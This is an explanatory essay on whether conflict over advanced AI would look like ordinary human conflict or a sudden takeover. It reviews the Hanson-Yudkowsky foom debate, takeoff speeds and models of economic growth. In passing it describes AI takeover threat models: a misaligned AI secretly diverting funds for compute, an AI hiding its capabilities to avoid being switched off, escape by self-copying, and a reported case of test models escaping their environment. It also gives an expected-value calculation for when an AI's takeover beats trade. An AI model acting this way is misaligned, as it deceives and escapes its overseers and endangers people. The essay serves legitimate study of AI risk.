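# Would conflicts over advanced AI resemble past human conflicts or a sudden takeover?

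## What kinds of conflict are in dispute, and what would "familiar" or "sudden" mean?

People who study the long-term effects of artificial intelligence disagree about what a serious conflict over it would look like. Some expect conflicts like those in economic and political history, in which firms compete and sue each other, governments regulate and threaten, groups bargain over who gets what, and coups or wars occasionally break out. Others expect AI abilities to grow so fast that one company, state or AI system gains overwhelming power before anyone can respond. The best-known debate over this question took place on a blog in 2008, between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Other writers have since taken up both positions.

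Hanson still holds the familiar view. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he wrote that the most likely future "looks like lawful capitalism". In that future, many organisations supply many AIs, the best AI in each area has similarly able competitors, and law and customers push suppliers to keep their products civil. The worst failures he foresees there resemble military coups, or managers stealing from a firm's owners. He was replying in part to Yudkowsky, who had written in *Time* that if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI under roughly present conditions, it would most likely kill everybody on Earth.

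Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about several things: how fast AI will improve, how many parties will have it, who will be on each side, and whether anyone will be killed. Another writer can agree with Hanson about one of these and with Yudkowsky about another, so not every view fits on a single line between theirs.

### Who would be in conflict with whom

People, firms and states can fight over who builds and controls AI, and they have already begun to do so in courts and government offices. *Battle with Anthropic is the start of a new conflict*, a 2026 opinion column in the Oman Observer, described a White House that had twice used regulatory powers against Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models. In one case, the Pentagon tried to cut the company out of government supply chains after a dispute about the wartime use of its models. Such conflicts don't require anyone to believe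 that an AI has goals of its own. The parties are of a kind familiar from past conflicts, and they fight over AI or use it as a weapon.

AIs and humans can also come into conflict with each other, but only if the AI is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with those of the people it affects. For example, an AI that manages a company's investments might quietly divert money to buy computing power for itself, because more resources would help it with almost any goal. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, limits his analysis to AIs that have conflicting goals, can reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems would pose little risk, and he says theories of war would be as irrelevant to much stronger ones as they are to humans who step on ant-hills. Much of the disagreement between the two camps depends on how long AIs stay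 in this middle range, since there would be time for threats, offers and deals if they spent years there but not if they passed through it in a week.

People also disagree with one another about whether such minds should exist, and what rights they should have if they do. By Hanson's count, ten thousand people had signed a 2023 petition for a six-month moratorium on AI research, and Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite worldwide shutdown. On rights, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in the *Virginia Law Review* that current law puts humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. They think certain legal rights for AIs would lower the danger. Hanson reached a similar conclusion by considering wages. AIs are easy to copy, so competition would hold their pay near subsistence, and owners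 would lose little by leaving them free, whereas enslaved AIs might revolt. If either argument is right, an ordinary political fight among humans over AIs' legal status could decide whether humans and AIs ever go to war.

Brain emulations make the question of rights harder. A brain emulation, which Hanson calls an "em", is a computer model of a particular human brain that thinks and acts as that person would. A law firm might scan its best litigator and run a thousand copies, each remembering the litigator's childhood. Hanson sees ems as far more human than other kinds of AI, and it is not obvious which side they would join in a war between humans and AIs. Ems matter less to the debate now than they did in 2008 because, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out, machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading.

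### The vocabulary of takeoff

A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. It might begin when an AI can do the job of a competent engineer and end when no team of humans can follow its work. A fast takeoff lasts hours to months, which is too short for most institutions to respond. A legislature, for example, could not draft a bill before the takeoff was over. A slow takeoff takes years or decades, with large economic effects visible along the way.

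Writers draw the line between fast and slow takeoff in different places. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who took over much of Hanson's side of the argument, defines it by world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, or grows a little under 3% a year. He predicts a "slow" takeoff, in which output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even that would be an upheaval, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. The LessWrong post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects to the word because people usually use it to mean smooth, and a smooth takeoff could well finish at an earlier date, since AI would be helping to develop AI from early on.

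Smooth progress does not guarantee mild results either. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare AI progress to nuclear fission. A chain reaction peters out if each neutron yields slightly less than one new neutron on average, but it grows if that yield rises slightly above one, even though the yield itself has not jumped.

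Most writers think a fast takeoff would come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes better AI, which then does that research better. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes one turn of this loop. An AI finds a better algorithm, its developer spends about three months using it to train a successor, and the successor looks for the next improvement. If one project runs this loop well ahead of everybody else, it could pull far ahead of the rest of the world, which is called a local takeoff. For example, a laboratory that kept its best training method secret might after a year have an AI more capable than all its rivals' systems together.

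A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. A state whose AI could disable every rival's nuclear weapons in an afternoon would have one. But the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo notes in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that the holder might be too cautious or too ethical to use it, or might try and fail.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-maker at the top that can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that spread everywhere because its followers favored one another. In the last case, a singleton could form without conquest and without anyone ever holding a decisive strategic advantage.

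### Speed, concentration, sides and violence

Speed and concentration of power tend to go together. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, explains that the first system to improve rapidly might get too far ahead for others to catch up, while a slower process gives rivals time. But the chapter treats the two as separate dimensions, and all four combinations of fast or slow change with concentrated or dispersed power are easy to describe.

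The fast and concentrated case is what Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion. AI automates the work of AI researchers, and better software alone is enough to make progress accelerate. No one has to build a factory, so the delays are short. Whoever already has the most chips and the best algorithms gets there first. That is most likely someone in the United States, and power could end up in one country or even one company.

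A takeoff could be just as fast and leave power widely spread. This could happen if someone published a much more efficient way to build AI when firms on every continent already owned enough hardware to use it. CeSIA calls this unused capacity a hardware overhang. Within weeks, dozens of firms would be running very capable systems, and none would have much of a lead. Governments would have no more time to react than in the software explosion, but there would be no single winner to fear or bargain with.

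Kokotajlo describes the slow and concentrated case. He argued that a 30-year technological lead was probably enough for domination during and after the Industrial Revolution, so if progress runs ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of between about four months and three years might be enough. He later found a mistake in this argument. When most progress comes from ideas that everybody can use, the leader's advantage in time shrinks automatically as progress speeds up. A narrower scenario survives, in which a single corporation does perhaps 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, and then gains control of its own government without violence, through lobbying, activism and some skulduggery.

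Most people would call slow, widely shared AI progress the familiar picture. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this picture before arguing against it. In it, growth is spread among many projects and shared through trade and theft, and coalitions form to balance whoever is ahead. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* draws on the slow and uncertain spread of past technologies and treats AI as a tool that humans can keep under control. Forethought describes a more dramatic version, in which software gains run out and further progress needs new chips, mines, power stations and factories. New chip factories take years to build. Power would then spread across the industrial base, and the countries that matter would include Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands, China and the Gulf states. Even this process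 would start slowly but could eventually become extremely fast.

None of the four cases specifies who the parties are. In the software explosion, the winner might be a company's executives with an obedient AI or an AI that has escaped their control, with the same speed and concentration of power either way. Hanson thinks that if AIs did seize property violently, a coalition of many AIs and their allies would do it, much as in past revolutions. Goldstein's list of possible opponents includes a single superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical copies, and a union, corporation or government of different AIs. He also thinks AIs and humans might fight civil wars inside existing countries, as ethnic groups do.

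The level of violence also varies separately. Goldstein notes that most conflicts do not end in war, because war destroys things that both sides want. Whether that holds for AIs depends on what would stop the two sides from striking a deal. A gradual and very broad spread of AI could still end violently. In a talk called *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano described the route to catastrophe he considers most likely. In it, AIs run warehouses, factories and data centres, write most code, handle complicated litigation and make most trades before anything bad happens. Someone who lived through it would see decades' worth of familiar economic change and then an unprecedented takeover.

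### What each camp expects to see first

If the familiar view is right, there should be many warning signs. Astral Codex Ten explains Christiano's reasoning that a slightly worse version of a transformative machine is still worth a lot of money, so revenue and output should climb well before AI becomes dangerous. By then it would be obvious that something enormous was happening, and people would have had time to test weaker systems and involve governments. Hanson expects developers to pay for the harm their AIs do, which implies earlier lawsuits and insurance claims. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thought it unlikely that AI would arrive in a single jump large enough to escape notice. For conflict between AIs and humans, Goldstein outlines a series of steps: strikes at companies that employ AI workers, shared funds for research, collective voting, AI police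 forces, and finally taxes backed by force. Anyone could watch a movement take these steps, and a war at the end of them would probably follow failed negotiations.

Those who expect a sudden takeover predict little or no public warning, and not all of their reasons depend on a jump in ability. Regulation can keep useful but imperfect products off the market, so the economic signs may never appear. Yudkowsky has seriously suggested that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car. An AI that expected humans to switch it off would also have a motive to hide how capable it was. Steady progress can also go unnoticed for a long time. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, an AI's effective IQ triples every year: going from 5 to 15 produces a paper in a third-tier journal, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society. In If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Will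 there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." Any clear disaster beforehand would almost certainly come from a much weaker AI.

This makes the sudden view hard to test, since both a quiet decade and a run of accidents would fit it. But Astral Codex Ten attaches one checkable prediction to a fast takeoff, that conventional wisdom would still put transformative AI thirty years away when it arrived. Conventional wisdom no longer puts it that far away. *Preparing for a Warning Shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes a middle position. It does not claim that warning shots are likely, but finds it increasingly plausible that partial or ambiguous signals will come before a catastrophe.

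In 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI developer, is warning the public about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor without human help. The company wrote that an AI able to do this did not yet exist, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, because they now delegate much of the work of AI development to AI. OpenAI, another leading developer, disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped the test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI on AI Incidents*, from the American arbitration firm JAMS, treats the episode as an early example of a new category of legal dispute. When JAMS published it, investigators had not yet established the exact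 sequence of events, the extent of the harm or who was responsible.

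## What did Hanson, Yudkowsky and Shulman disagree about in 2008?

In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether an AI could improve itself fast enough to leave the rest of the world behind, in a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. They called such a burst of improvement "foom". Carl Shulman, who writes about the future of AI, and the economist James Miller contributed guest posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and many of the comments. About ten days in, the discussion turned to the possibility of war. Shulman and Miller expected governments to seize the technology or race each other for it. Hanson thought such talk could help cause a war.

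### What a government would do with cheap emulations

Hanson began with brain emulations, or ems, because he understood that route to AI best. In his scenario, dozens of groups start em projects once a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars. Most fail within a decade. One project finally makes a sane, cooperative em, and its closest rival is probably no more than about a year behind. The projects then compete to make and sell ems that are cheaper than human workers. The leader might earn trillions, and a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution. But Hanson expected leaks of knowledge between projects to keep leads short, and self-interest to restrain the rich and powerful as it always had.

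Shulman doubted that any government would let the company get that far. Cheap ems would push wages below what a human needs to live on and upset the military balance. Democracies would have to deny ems the vote or hand political power to them. He thought any American or Chinese president who understood this would nationalise the firm. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, he added that a government could use national security laws to take the technology, then give the project a large share of the country's server farms. Millions of em researchers could then work on improving ems, and Shulman used a simple growth equation to argue that progress would explode.

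In his comments, such a state might next scan only a few people, chosen for their intelligence, expertise and loyalty. It would test copies of them exhaustively, some to destruction, and regularly reset the ems to an earlier saved version so that their values did not drift. Some ems would control military robots, others would watch the population, and others would do research at a thousand or a million times human speed. The state would no longer have to fear a revolt, and its nuclear weapons would deter foreign attack as they do today. Within days, the ems would build new infrastructure and extend the state's control to the rest of the planet.

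Hanson replied that these were "crazy paranoid rants". He argued that a project seeking profits would scan people who earned high wages, who were unlikely to be fanatics. He added that copies of one person might not stay united, since twins fight and ideologues split into factions. These are reasonable objections to the idea of a conspiracy inside a company. They have less force against a scenario in which a government picks people for loyalty and keeps resetting their copies, although Shulman had no evidence that the tests and resets would work.

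They also disagreed about why powerful groups usually leave weaker ones alone. Shulman thought this was partly because the powerful can trade with the weak or tax them. If human labour became worth less than the cost of keeping a human alive, that reason would disappear, leaving only altruistic ones. Even then, he expected most leading powers to begin by disarming everyone else and to kill only as needed to stop others from developing similar abilities.

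Hanson expected ordinary humans to keep their wealth by owning capital, such as the computers that ems run on. Shulman disputed this in *"Evicting" Brain Emulations*. In his example, millions of copies of a programmer, Alice, live on one of Google's server farms and specialise in one programming language. When a new language replaces it, copies of another programmer, Bob, do the new work more cheaply, and Google is about to evict the Alices, which means killing them. The Alices might use politics or violence to survive, and many other ems who expect the same fate might help them. Shulman argued that ems will probably take the property of capital owners unless they can be made to submit to eviction, and that a government could use ems that obedient to conquer the world.

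An outcome between these two is possible. Human workers often accept mass layoffs that are legal, but would not break the law to help a general seize power. Ems might do the same if they had savings, or if an owner had to store an evicted em instead of deleting it. But human owners would then depend on ems' respect for the law, not on property rights alone.

### Miller's race between the United States and China

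Miller thought that a race could begin while ems were still useless as workers. In *Billion Dollar Bots*, a group with $300 million rents off-peak computing power instead of buying a computer. That gets it roughly $3 billion worth of hardware for a thousand hours, enough to prove that its em works. The em is very expensive and might need ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. But computers keep getting cheaper, so everyone then expects to see ems remake society in their lifetime.

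Governments would then spend trillions on projects like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Miller thought the American and Chinese militaries might fall into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each took huge risks to win although both would prefer that everyone slow down to make sure ems were friendly. He hoped the American lead would be so large that China would not try to catch up and the United States could go slowly, but he doubted this would happen, given China's economic growth.

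In this scenario, the technology improves slowly at first and the danger comes from what people expect, so a dangerous race between states doesn't require a fast takeoff. Hanson replied that there need not be a race to win, and promised a post on the subject.

### A lead of one day

Before Hanson wrote it, Yudkowsky had described a case in which a tiny lead would matter. *Total Nano Domination* is about molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that could build things from individual atoms, including copies of themselves. In his scenario, such machines already exist, several countries are racing to make working ems, and one succeeds a day before the others. Its ems run at ten thousand times human speed, so an hour gives them about a year to improve themselves. If they use that year to reach a hundred thousand times human speed, the next hour gives them more than ten years, while the rival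 teams still need most of a day to finish.

Yudkowsky himself expected somebody to build a misaligned AI and the world to end soon afterwards, rather than this future. He was arguing that small leads grow faster when a group does more of its own manufacturing and research. Today, a laboratory that improves a battery by 50% only gets a news story, because somebody has to build a factory before the improvement is useful. If countries could rebuild all their equipment at once, the same improvement might set off a military crisis.

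### Hanson's reply

Hanson published *Total Tech Wars* two days later. He began by observing that any new technology makes some people richer than others and leaves some worse off. Digital cameras, for example, were good for electronics firms and terrible for companies that made film. So people can describe any new technology as a conflict.

They can also describe any conflict as a total war, in which the other side will accept only complete victory and every gain for one side is a loss for the other. People who believe this will refuse to cooperate with the enemy and will tolerate little disagreement at home. They will put all their resources into growing and fighting. They need not fight right away, because the best strategy may be to build up wealth quietly and turn it into weapons only at the end.

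Such a belief can be self-fulfilling. Hanson wrote that "a total war exists exactly when any substantial group believes it exists". If a powerful rival is preparing to destroy you, you may have to prepare to destroy it, even if you wanted peace. A large change in technology makes total war more tempting because the outcome is less certain, which gives hope to whoever is behind and frightens whoever is ahead.

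Hanson argued that the great majority of conflicts in modern society take place within systems of peace and property, where the winners get rich and rarely hurt others much by spending the money. He wanted em companies to seek profits too, and to depend on one another because they expected others to do the same. He thought that big technologies do not generally lead to total war, so anyone who expected this one to do so had to explain what made it different. He also thought people should avoid discussing it in ways that rivals could take as a sign of hostile plans.

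Hanson accepted that an em transition could be rough. If scanning and brain modelling were ready before computers became cheap, ems would replace human workers gradually. But if computers were already cheap when one group made the last breakthrough in modelling, that group could suddenly gain enormous wealth. If it believed it was in a total war, it might use that wealth to gain an overwhelming military advantage.

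Hanson's argument works well against anyone who expects war merely because the change is big, but it is weaker as a forecast of peace. Hanson had said that war is rare and becoming rarer, and Miller answered that this is mostly because war is no longer profitable. Miller wrote that among the Yanomamö, a people of the Amazon, more than a third of men die from warfare. The modern record is therefore a good guide only if the new technology doesn't greatly change the rewards for fighting.

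Hanson thought it would. He said ems were nothing like nuclear weapons, which are only good for war, and that firms and nations would adopt ems because they cut costs. Shulman found it easier to imagine governments letting private citizens own nuclear missiles than letting private firms develop ems without control. But he didn't think war was inevitable. Countries that saw a technology coming that would let one side win everything could either trust the leading developer's motives or sign treaties backed by inspections, and he preferred treaties.

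### Ten for trading, a thousand for taking over

Yudkowsky objected that he had never used a phrase as inflammatory as "total tech war". He preferred "winner take all", because one side could win everything without fighting. He then asked Hanson to imagine a misaligned AI that has just gained a decisive advantage, for example because it alone has nanotechnology. By the AI's own goals, sharing its technology and trading would be worth 10 units, and taking over the universe would be worth 1,000. Yudkowsky expected the AI to take over, as a matter of simple decision theory.

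This comparison assumes that a takeover always works and that attempting it doesn't reduce the AI's payoff. Suppose instead that it works with probability *p*, that the AI gets −*F* if it fails, and that the attempt reduces the payoff by *C* either way. The expected value of trying is then 1,000*p* − *F*(1 − *p*) − *C*, which is more than 10 only if *p* is greater than (10 + *F* + *C*) / (1,000 + *F*).

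| Loss if the takeover fails (*F*) | Cost of trying (*C*) | Takeover beats trade if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 50 | about 15% |
| 0 | 500 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 100 | about 56% |

So the risk of failure alone does not make trade the better choice. With Yudkowsky's numbers, a 2% chance of success is enough to justify an attack if failure would lose the AI only the gains from trade. The AI would be cautious only if failure or the attempt itself did it great harm, or if trade were worth much more. If peaceful trade were worth 500, for example, the AI would need better than even odds, even if it had nothing else to lose. The comparison also leaves out the option of trading now and attacking later, when the AI's chances were better.

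Hanson replied that if an "unfriendly" AI meant one that saw itself in a total war, then of course it would fight, but Yudkowsky had not yet defined the word. A larger problem with using the comparison to argue about the future is that it begins with an AI that already has a decisive advantage, so it can't show that any AI will get one.

### Three technology landscapes

Yudkowsky addressed this gap by describing three ways technology might develop, which he called landscapes. In a smooth landscape, nobody can pull far enough ahead to dominate, even if every group keeps its discoveries secret.

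In a somewhat steep landscape, the outcome depends on whether people share their progress. If they do, the leader makes only a small part of the progress it uses and can't get far ahead. If they don't, small differences in speed compound. For example, if two countries start level and one improves its technology by 50% a year while the other improves by 30%, the first will be about four times as advanced after ten years.

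If a single discovery can make AI much more capable, the next group to make one may be able to take over the world, even if every group has shared everything until then. A group could also leave a sharing agreement, keep reading what others publish, and build up a private lead.

Yudkowsky argued that a war can be a self-fulfilling prophecy only in the somewhat steep landscape, where groups that expect a winner-take-all contest stop sharing, which lets one of them win everything. Nobody wins everything in a smooth landscape, whatever people believe, and somebody gets the chance to take over in a landscape with cliffs even if everyone expected peace. He thought that nanotechnology probably had a somewhat steep landscape and that AI had one with cliffs.

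He was right about domination, but belief can still cause a war in the other two landscapes. A general who thinks a rival is about to become unbeatable can order an attack, even if nobody could ever become unbeatable. In a landscape with cliffs, governments' beliefs still affect whether they race towards the edge or agree on inspections first.

He gave his reasons for expecting sudden jumps in a comment below *Total Nano Domination*. He argued that an AI can improve its own ability to make improvements. Computers were already more powerful than anyone knew how to exploit, so a better program could make a sudden difference. He expected single insights to matter more in AI than in nanotechnology, which would create larger gaps between projects. AIs with different designs would also find it hard to use each other's improvements, and humans could not install those improvements in their own brains.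 So even if many misaligned AIs developed together and traded, they might reach a compromise among themselves and consume the biosphere.

Hanson asked why one AI's discoveries would not soon spread to the others, and why even an unfriendly AI would not use them to trade. Later events have supported each side on different points. AI now depends on enormous investment in computing power by large projects that sell their output to the world, which is much closer to what Hanson expected. But general-purpose AI arrived far sooner than he expected.

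If cliffs exist, Hanson's hopes for peace and property are hard to rely on. Property rights restrain a winner only while somebody can enforce them. Shulman had made this point about a firm that borrows money to pay for an intelligence explosion. If the firm succeeded, its lenders could no longer recover their money through the courts and would have to rely on its honour. The peaceful history of past technologies is some evidence against cliffs, but people who found one couldn't use that history to decide what to do.

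### Would they have been on the same side?

In *Singletons Rule OK*, Yudkowsky (2008) tried to separate the opportunity to take over from what a group does with it. He defined a winner-take-all technology as one that tends to give a single group the option of becoming a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-maker at the top. The group might not take that option, or might take it and leave everyone free to live as they liked.

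Yudkowsky found a future without a singleton abhorrent. He thought that because everybody could attack everybody else, they would all have to spend vast resources on defence, and most would end up racing to seize what was left of the universe. Nobody could stop a sadist in some remote star system from torturing enormous numbers of captive minds. If AI improved too slowly for a takeover, he would still have wanted ems to set up a central order under something like majority vote.

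Hanson agreed that people might want a singleton if they could choose what kind to have, but he worried that creating one might require total war.

Yudkowsky asked what Hanson would do if he turned out to be wrong about winner-take-all technology. Hanson said that if he knew he was in a total war, he would fight to win, or failing that, to help the people who most shared his values win. Yudkowsky thought Hanson was giving up too early, since someone who came to believe in sudden local jumps in ability should first look for a way to avoid the war. He had already mentioned the possibility of developers making binding agreements and checking each other's source code.

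Hanson then made his largest concession, writing that he "might well join your coalition" given Yudkowsky's assumptions. But he still thought that people who announced they were building an AI to take over the world were declaring total war on everyone else. Yudkowsky replied that he was only writing a computer program, had not stabbed anyone in the throat, and cooperated with the world whenever he shopped at a supermarket.

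Hanson compared an AI taking over the world to a human stepping on an ant. The human might not call it a total war, but the ant might. A human who announced the plan and badly underestimated the ant could get hurt. So if AIs can't easily take over the world, projects that say they plan to have one do so could cause a serious and harmful conflict. The warning matters even if Yudkowsky was right about cliffs, because a rival government that hears such an announcement may not know which of them is right, and may attack the project either way.

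### The speed that Hanson could not accept

Hanson (2008) summarised and responded to Yudkowsky's position in *Stuck In Throat*. He agreed that if an AI could take over the world without warning, and nobody could stop others from trying to build one, the only reasonable strategy was to try to be first with an AI whose goals were known and carefully chosen. But he doubted the premises. He questioned whether a single measure of "smarts" could capture most of what different AIs can do, and whether humans would soon find a design good enough to set off an intelligence explosion. He also suggested that an AI's creators might slow it down as it neared human level and check its goals, or that ems might be fast enough to keep track of it.

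Hanson found the speed of Yudkowsky's scenario the hardest part to accept. As he understood it, Yudkowsky thought that an AI would probably go from much stupider than humans to much smarter in less than a week, with its abilities doubling in perhaps an hour. Hanson found this far out of proportion to past growth rates and to what most AI researchers he had spoken to expected, and he wrote that he was still waiting for Yudkowsky's detailed arguments for it. The speed of growth determines how much a small lead matters. If abilities double every year, a project that is one day ahead of its rivals is about 0.2% more capable. If they double every hour, it is almost 17 million times more capable by the time its rivals reach the point where it started. Growth that fast would be over before rivals could catch up or anyone else could react.

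## How quickly could AI abilities grow, judged by past growth and by takeoff models?

Hanson doubted that AI abilities would grow as fast as Yudkowsky suggested, partly because of his own research on economic growth. He had found that the world economy has switched to a much faster growth rate at least twice, and he thought intelligent machines could cause another switch. But he doubted that it would happen inside a single project within a week.

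### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fitted curves to estimates of world output over the past two million years. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so economic historians estimate it from population. When people live near subsistence, twice the output means roughly twice the people. Hanson found that the estimates fit well with three long periods of steady growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry.

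He combined these periods in two ways. The simpler way adds them up, but it fits well only with an extra period between farming and industry, which he found hard to interpret. He preferred the second way, a formula that lets an old mode of growth give way to a new one either abruptly or gradually.

| Time for world output to double | Preferred formula | Simple sum |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 230,000 years |
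| Farming | 909 years | 860 years |
| Extra period, dominant from about 1730 | none | 58 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years |
| Next mode, if its speed-up matches an earlier one | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | about 3 weeks to 4 years |

The very narrow range for the next mode results only from choosing the preferred formula. The simple sum fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, but allows a doubling time about a hundred times longer. The preferred formula also implies that the industrial mode would take over in about 2020, with growth speeding up towards a doubling every six years, but growth has slowed since the 1970s.

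In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson used round figures. Past switches made growth 60 to 250 times faster, so he expected the economy to double every week to every month after the next one. (Dividing today's 15-year doubling time by those factors gives three weeks to three months. His shorter range fits the 6.3-year figure.) If the switch were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would start doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth. Within two more years, it might grow a million-fold.

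Hanson thought only a replacement for human labour could have such an effect, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. Even extraordinary nanotechnology would mainly cut the cost of equipment for manufacturing, which was less than a tenth of the American economy. Firms could build machine workers much faster than people can raise and educate children, and he thought this alone could double or quadruple growth rates. These workers would also keep getting cheaper as computers did. His argument doesn't require machines to be smarter than people or to improve themselves.

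An economy that doubled every two weeks would count as a fast takeoff, so Hanson's history supports Yudkowsky on speed more than it might seem to. But it also supports Hanson's view that the growth would be widely shared. He argued that improving one part of a large system usually improves the whole only slightly, and that the world economy has more parts than anything else people have made. Gains should therefore come from many places and add up smoothly.

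Farming spread unevenly. It began with a few of the world's roughly four million people, whose communities grew so fast that they came to make up most of the world's population. The change might not have seemed widely shared to the foragers who lived next to them.

### Does growth come in steps?

Others who have studied the same history doubt that it has steps. Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output took, starting from the year 0: 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. If growth had been steady throughout the farming era, the first few doublings would have taken about the same time. After 1975 the doublings grew longer again, to 20 years and more.

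The researcher Ben Garfinkel reviewed this evidence, and Christiano and David Roodman replied to him in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. Roodman has built his own model of long-run growth, in which the growth rate is proportional to output raised to a power *B*. Growth is steady if *B* is zero, but if *B* is above zero, each doubling is quicker than the last and output becomes infinite at a definite date. Roodman estimated *B* at about 0.55 for the period since 10,000 BCE, which means the growth rate rose by about 46% every time output doubled.

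Roodman then tested whether the Industrial Revolution could be random variation around this smooth curve. When he fitted the model to data up to 1700, it implied a roughly one-in-ten chance that output in 1820 would be as high as it was. He concluded that growth may well speed up in bursts.

Garfinkel thought that growth before modern times was most likely too messy for any simple curve to describe. Christiano partly agreed, accepting that the data are too poor to tell whether growth was already accelerating much before the Industrial Revolution. Roodman wrote that, with data this bad, advanced mathematics does not obviously give more insight than verbal argument.

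Bursts and smooth acceleration lead to similar forecasts if they continue. Roodman pointed out that if Hanson's next mode doubled output every few weeks, the one after it could arrive within days and double output in seconds. Hanson found that the best smooth accelerating curve reached infinity in 2004. Forecasts like these are a good reason not to rule out very fast growth, but a poor guide to when it will start or how fast it will be. Hanson's pattern has only two clear switches, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry.

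Christiano also described how a small sector could produce a burst of economic growth. If an automated part of the economy doubles every one to two years, it adds about five percentage points to annual growth when it reaches a tenth of world output, and about ten a year or two later. Growth in the whole economy would appear to change suddenly, although the automated sector had been growing steadily for years. He still thought this was unlikely to result in a fast takeoff as he defined it.

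### How often technology jumps

World output combines millions of products, so it could grow smoothly even if individual technologies often jumped. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for such jumps in measures like the height of buildings and the power of explosives. AI Impacts (2019) calculated the size of a jump by converting each new record into years of progress at the previous average rate, then subtracting the years that had actually passed. For example, if a record had risen by one metre every ten years and then rose by 12 metres in two years, that would be 120 years of progress, or a jump of 118 years. A record that stood still for a century and then returned to its old trend all at once would not count as a jump.

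Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported that across 37 trends, ten events clearly put a trend more than a century ahead of schedule. Another 53 events produced smaller jumps, or jumps in trends too irregular to be sure. The ten include the first nuclear weapons, which were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. Over about a thousand years before that, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful.

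About a third of the trends had at least one of the large jumps. Grace warned that this is at best an upper limit for technology in general, because people had suggested many of the trends for their apparent jumps. The average trend in Grace's sample had a large jump about once in a thousand years. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong post that began from a separate list of 50 technologies, estimated that about four would show a large, clear jump, and suggested that even four might be too many.

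The two AI trends in the study were smooth. Computer chess improved so steadily that a 2008 program stands out for being four years ahead of the trend. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the neural network boom, was only a few years ahead of its trend. Jumps were also less common in measures of overall performance than in secondary features, such as the size of ships. That supports Christiano, because AI companies work hardest on overall performance.

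Some of the jumps happened in a way that could easily apply to AI. Before 1919, nobody could fly across the Atlantic nonstop, so the fastest crossing was by ship. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect the record until they could fly about 1,600 miles. Then John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed at about four times the speed of the best liners. Similarly, an AI might get steadily better at breaking into computers but remain unable to survive outside its developer's control until it was good enough to copy itself to other machines and keep the copies running.

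However, several of the ten jumps gave their owners little power. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words and worked for about a month. The *Great Eastern*, a ship about five times as heavy as any before it, lost money for years. The German army's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was around one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. Of the ten, only nuclear weapons and the missiles that carry them transformed war. So a jump in an AI's score on a test need not give anyone a military advantage.

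People who expect a sudden takeover can reply that none of these inventions was a mind. Yudkowsky prefers to compare AI with the evolution of humans from chimpanzee-like ancestors, which turned an unimportant animal into one that rules the planet. Astral Codex Ten worked out how long an equivalent step would take in AI. Humans and chimpanzees separated about 7 million years ago, out of about 500 million years of animal evolution. The same share of the history of AI, which began in the 1950s, is about one year.

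Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, so a large, easy improvement could go unused for millions of years. AI companies are trying to make their products useful and would take an easy improvement as soon as they found it. Yudkowsky replied that evolution still produced a small change to a brain that improved it at almost everything, so such changes exist and engineers could come across one. Both points are reasonable and leave the question open. With enough comparisons to choose from, anyone can find one that suggests fast or slow AI progress, so it helps to look directly at how AI would speed up its own development.

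### Shulman's growth equation

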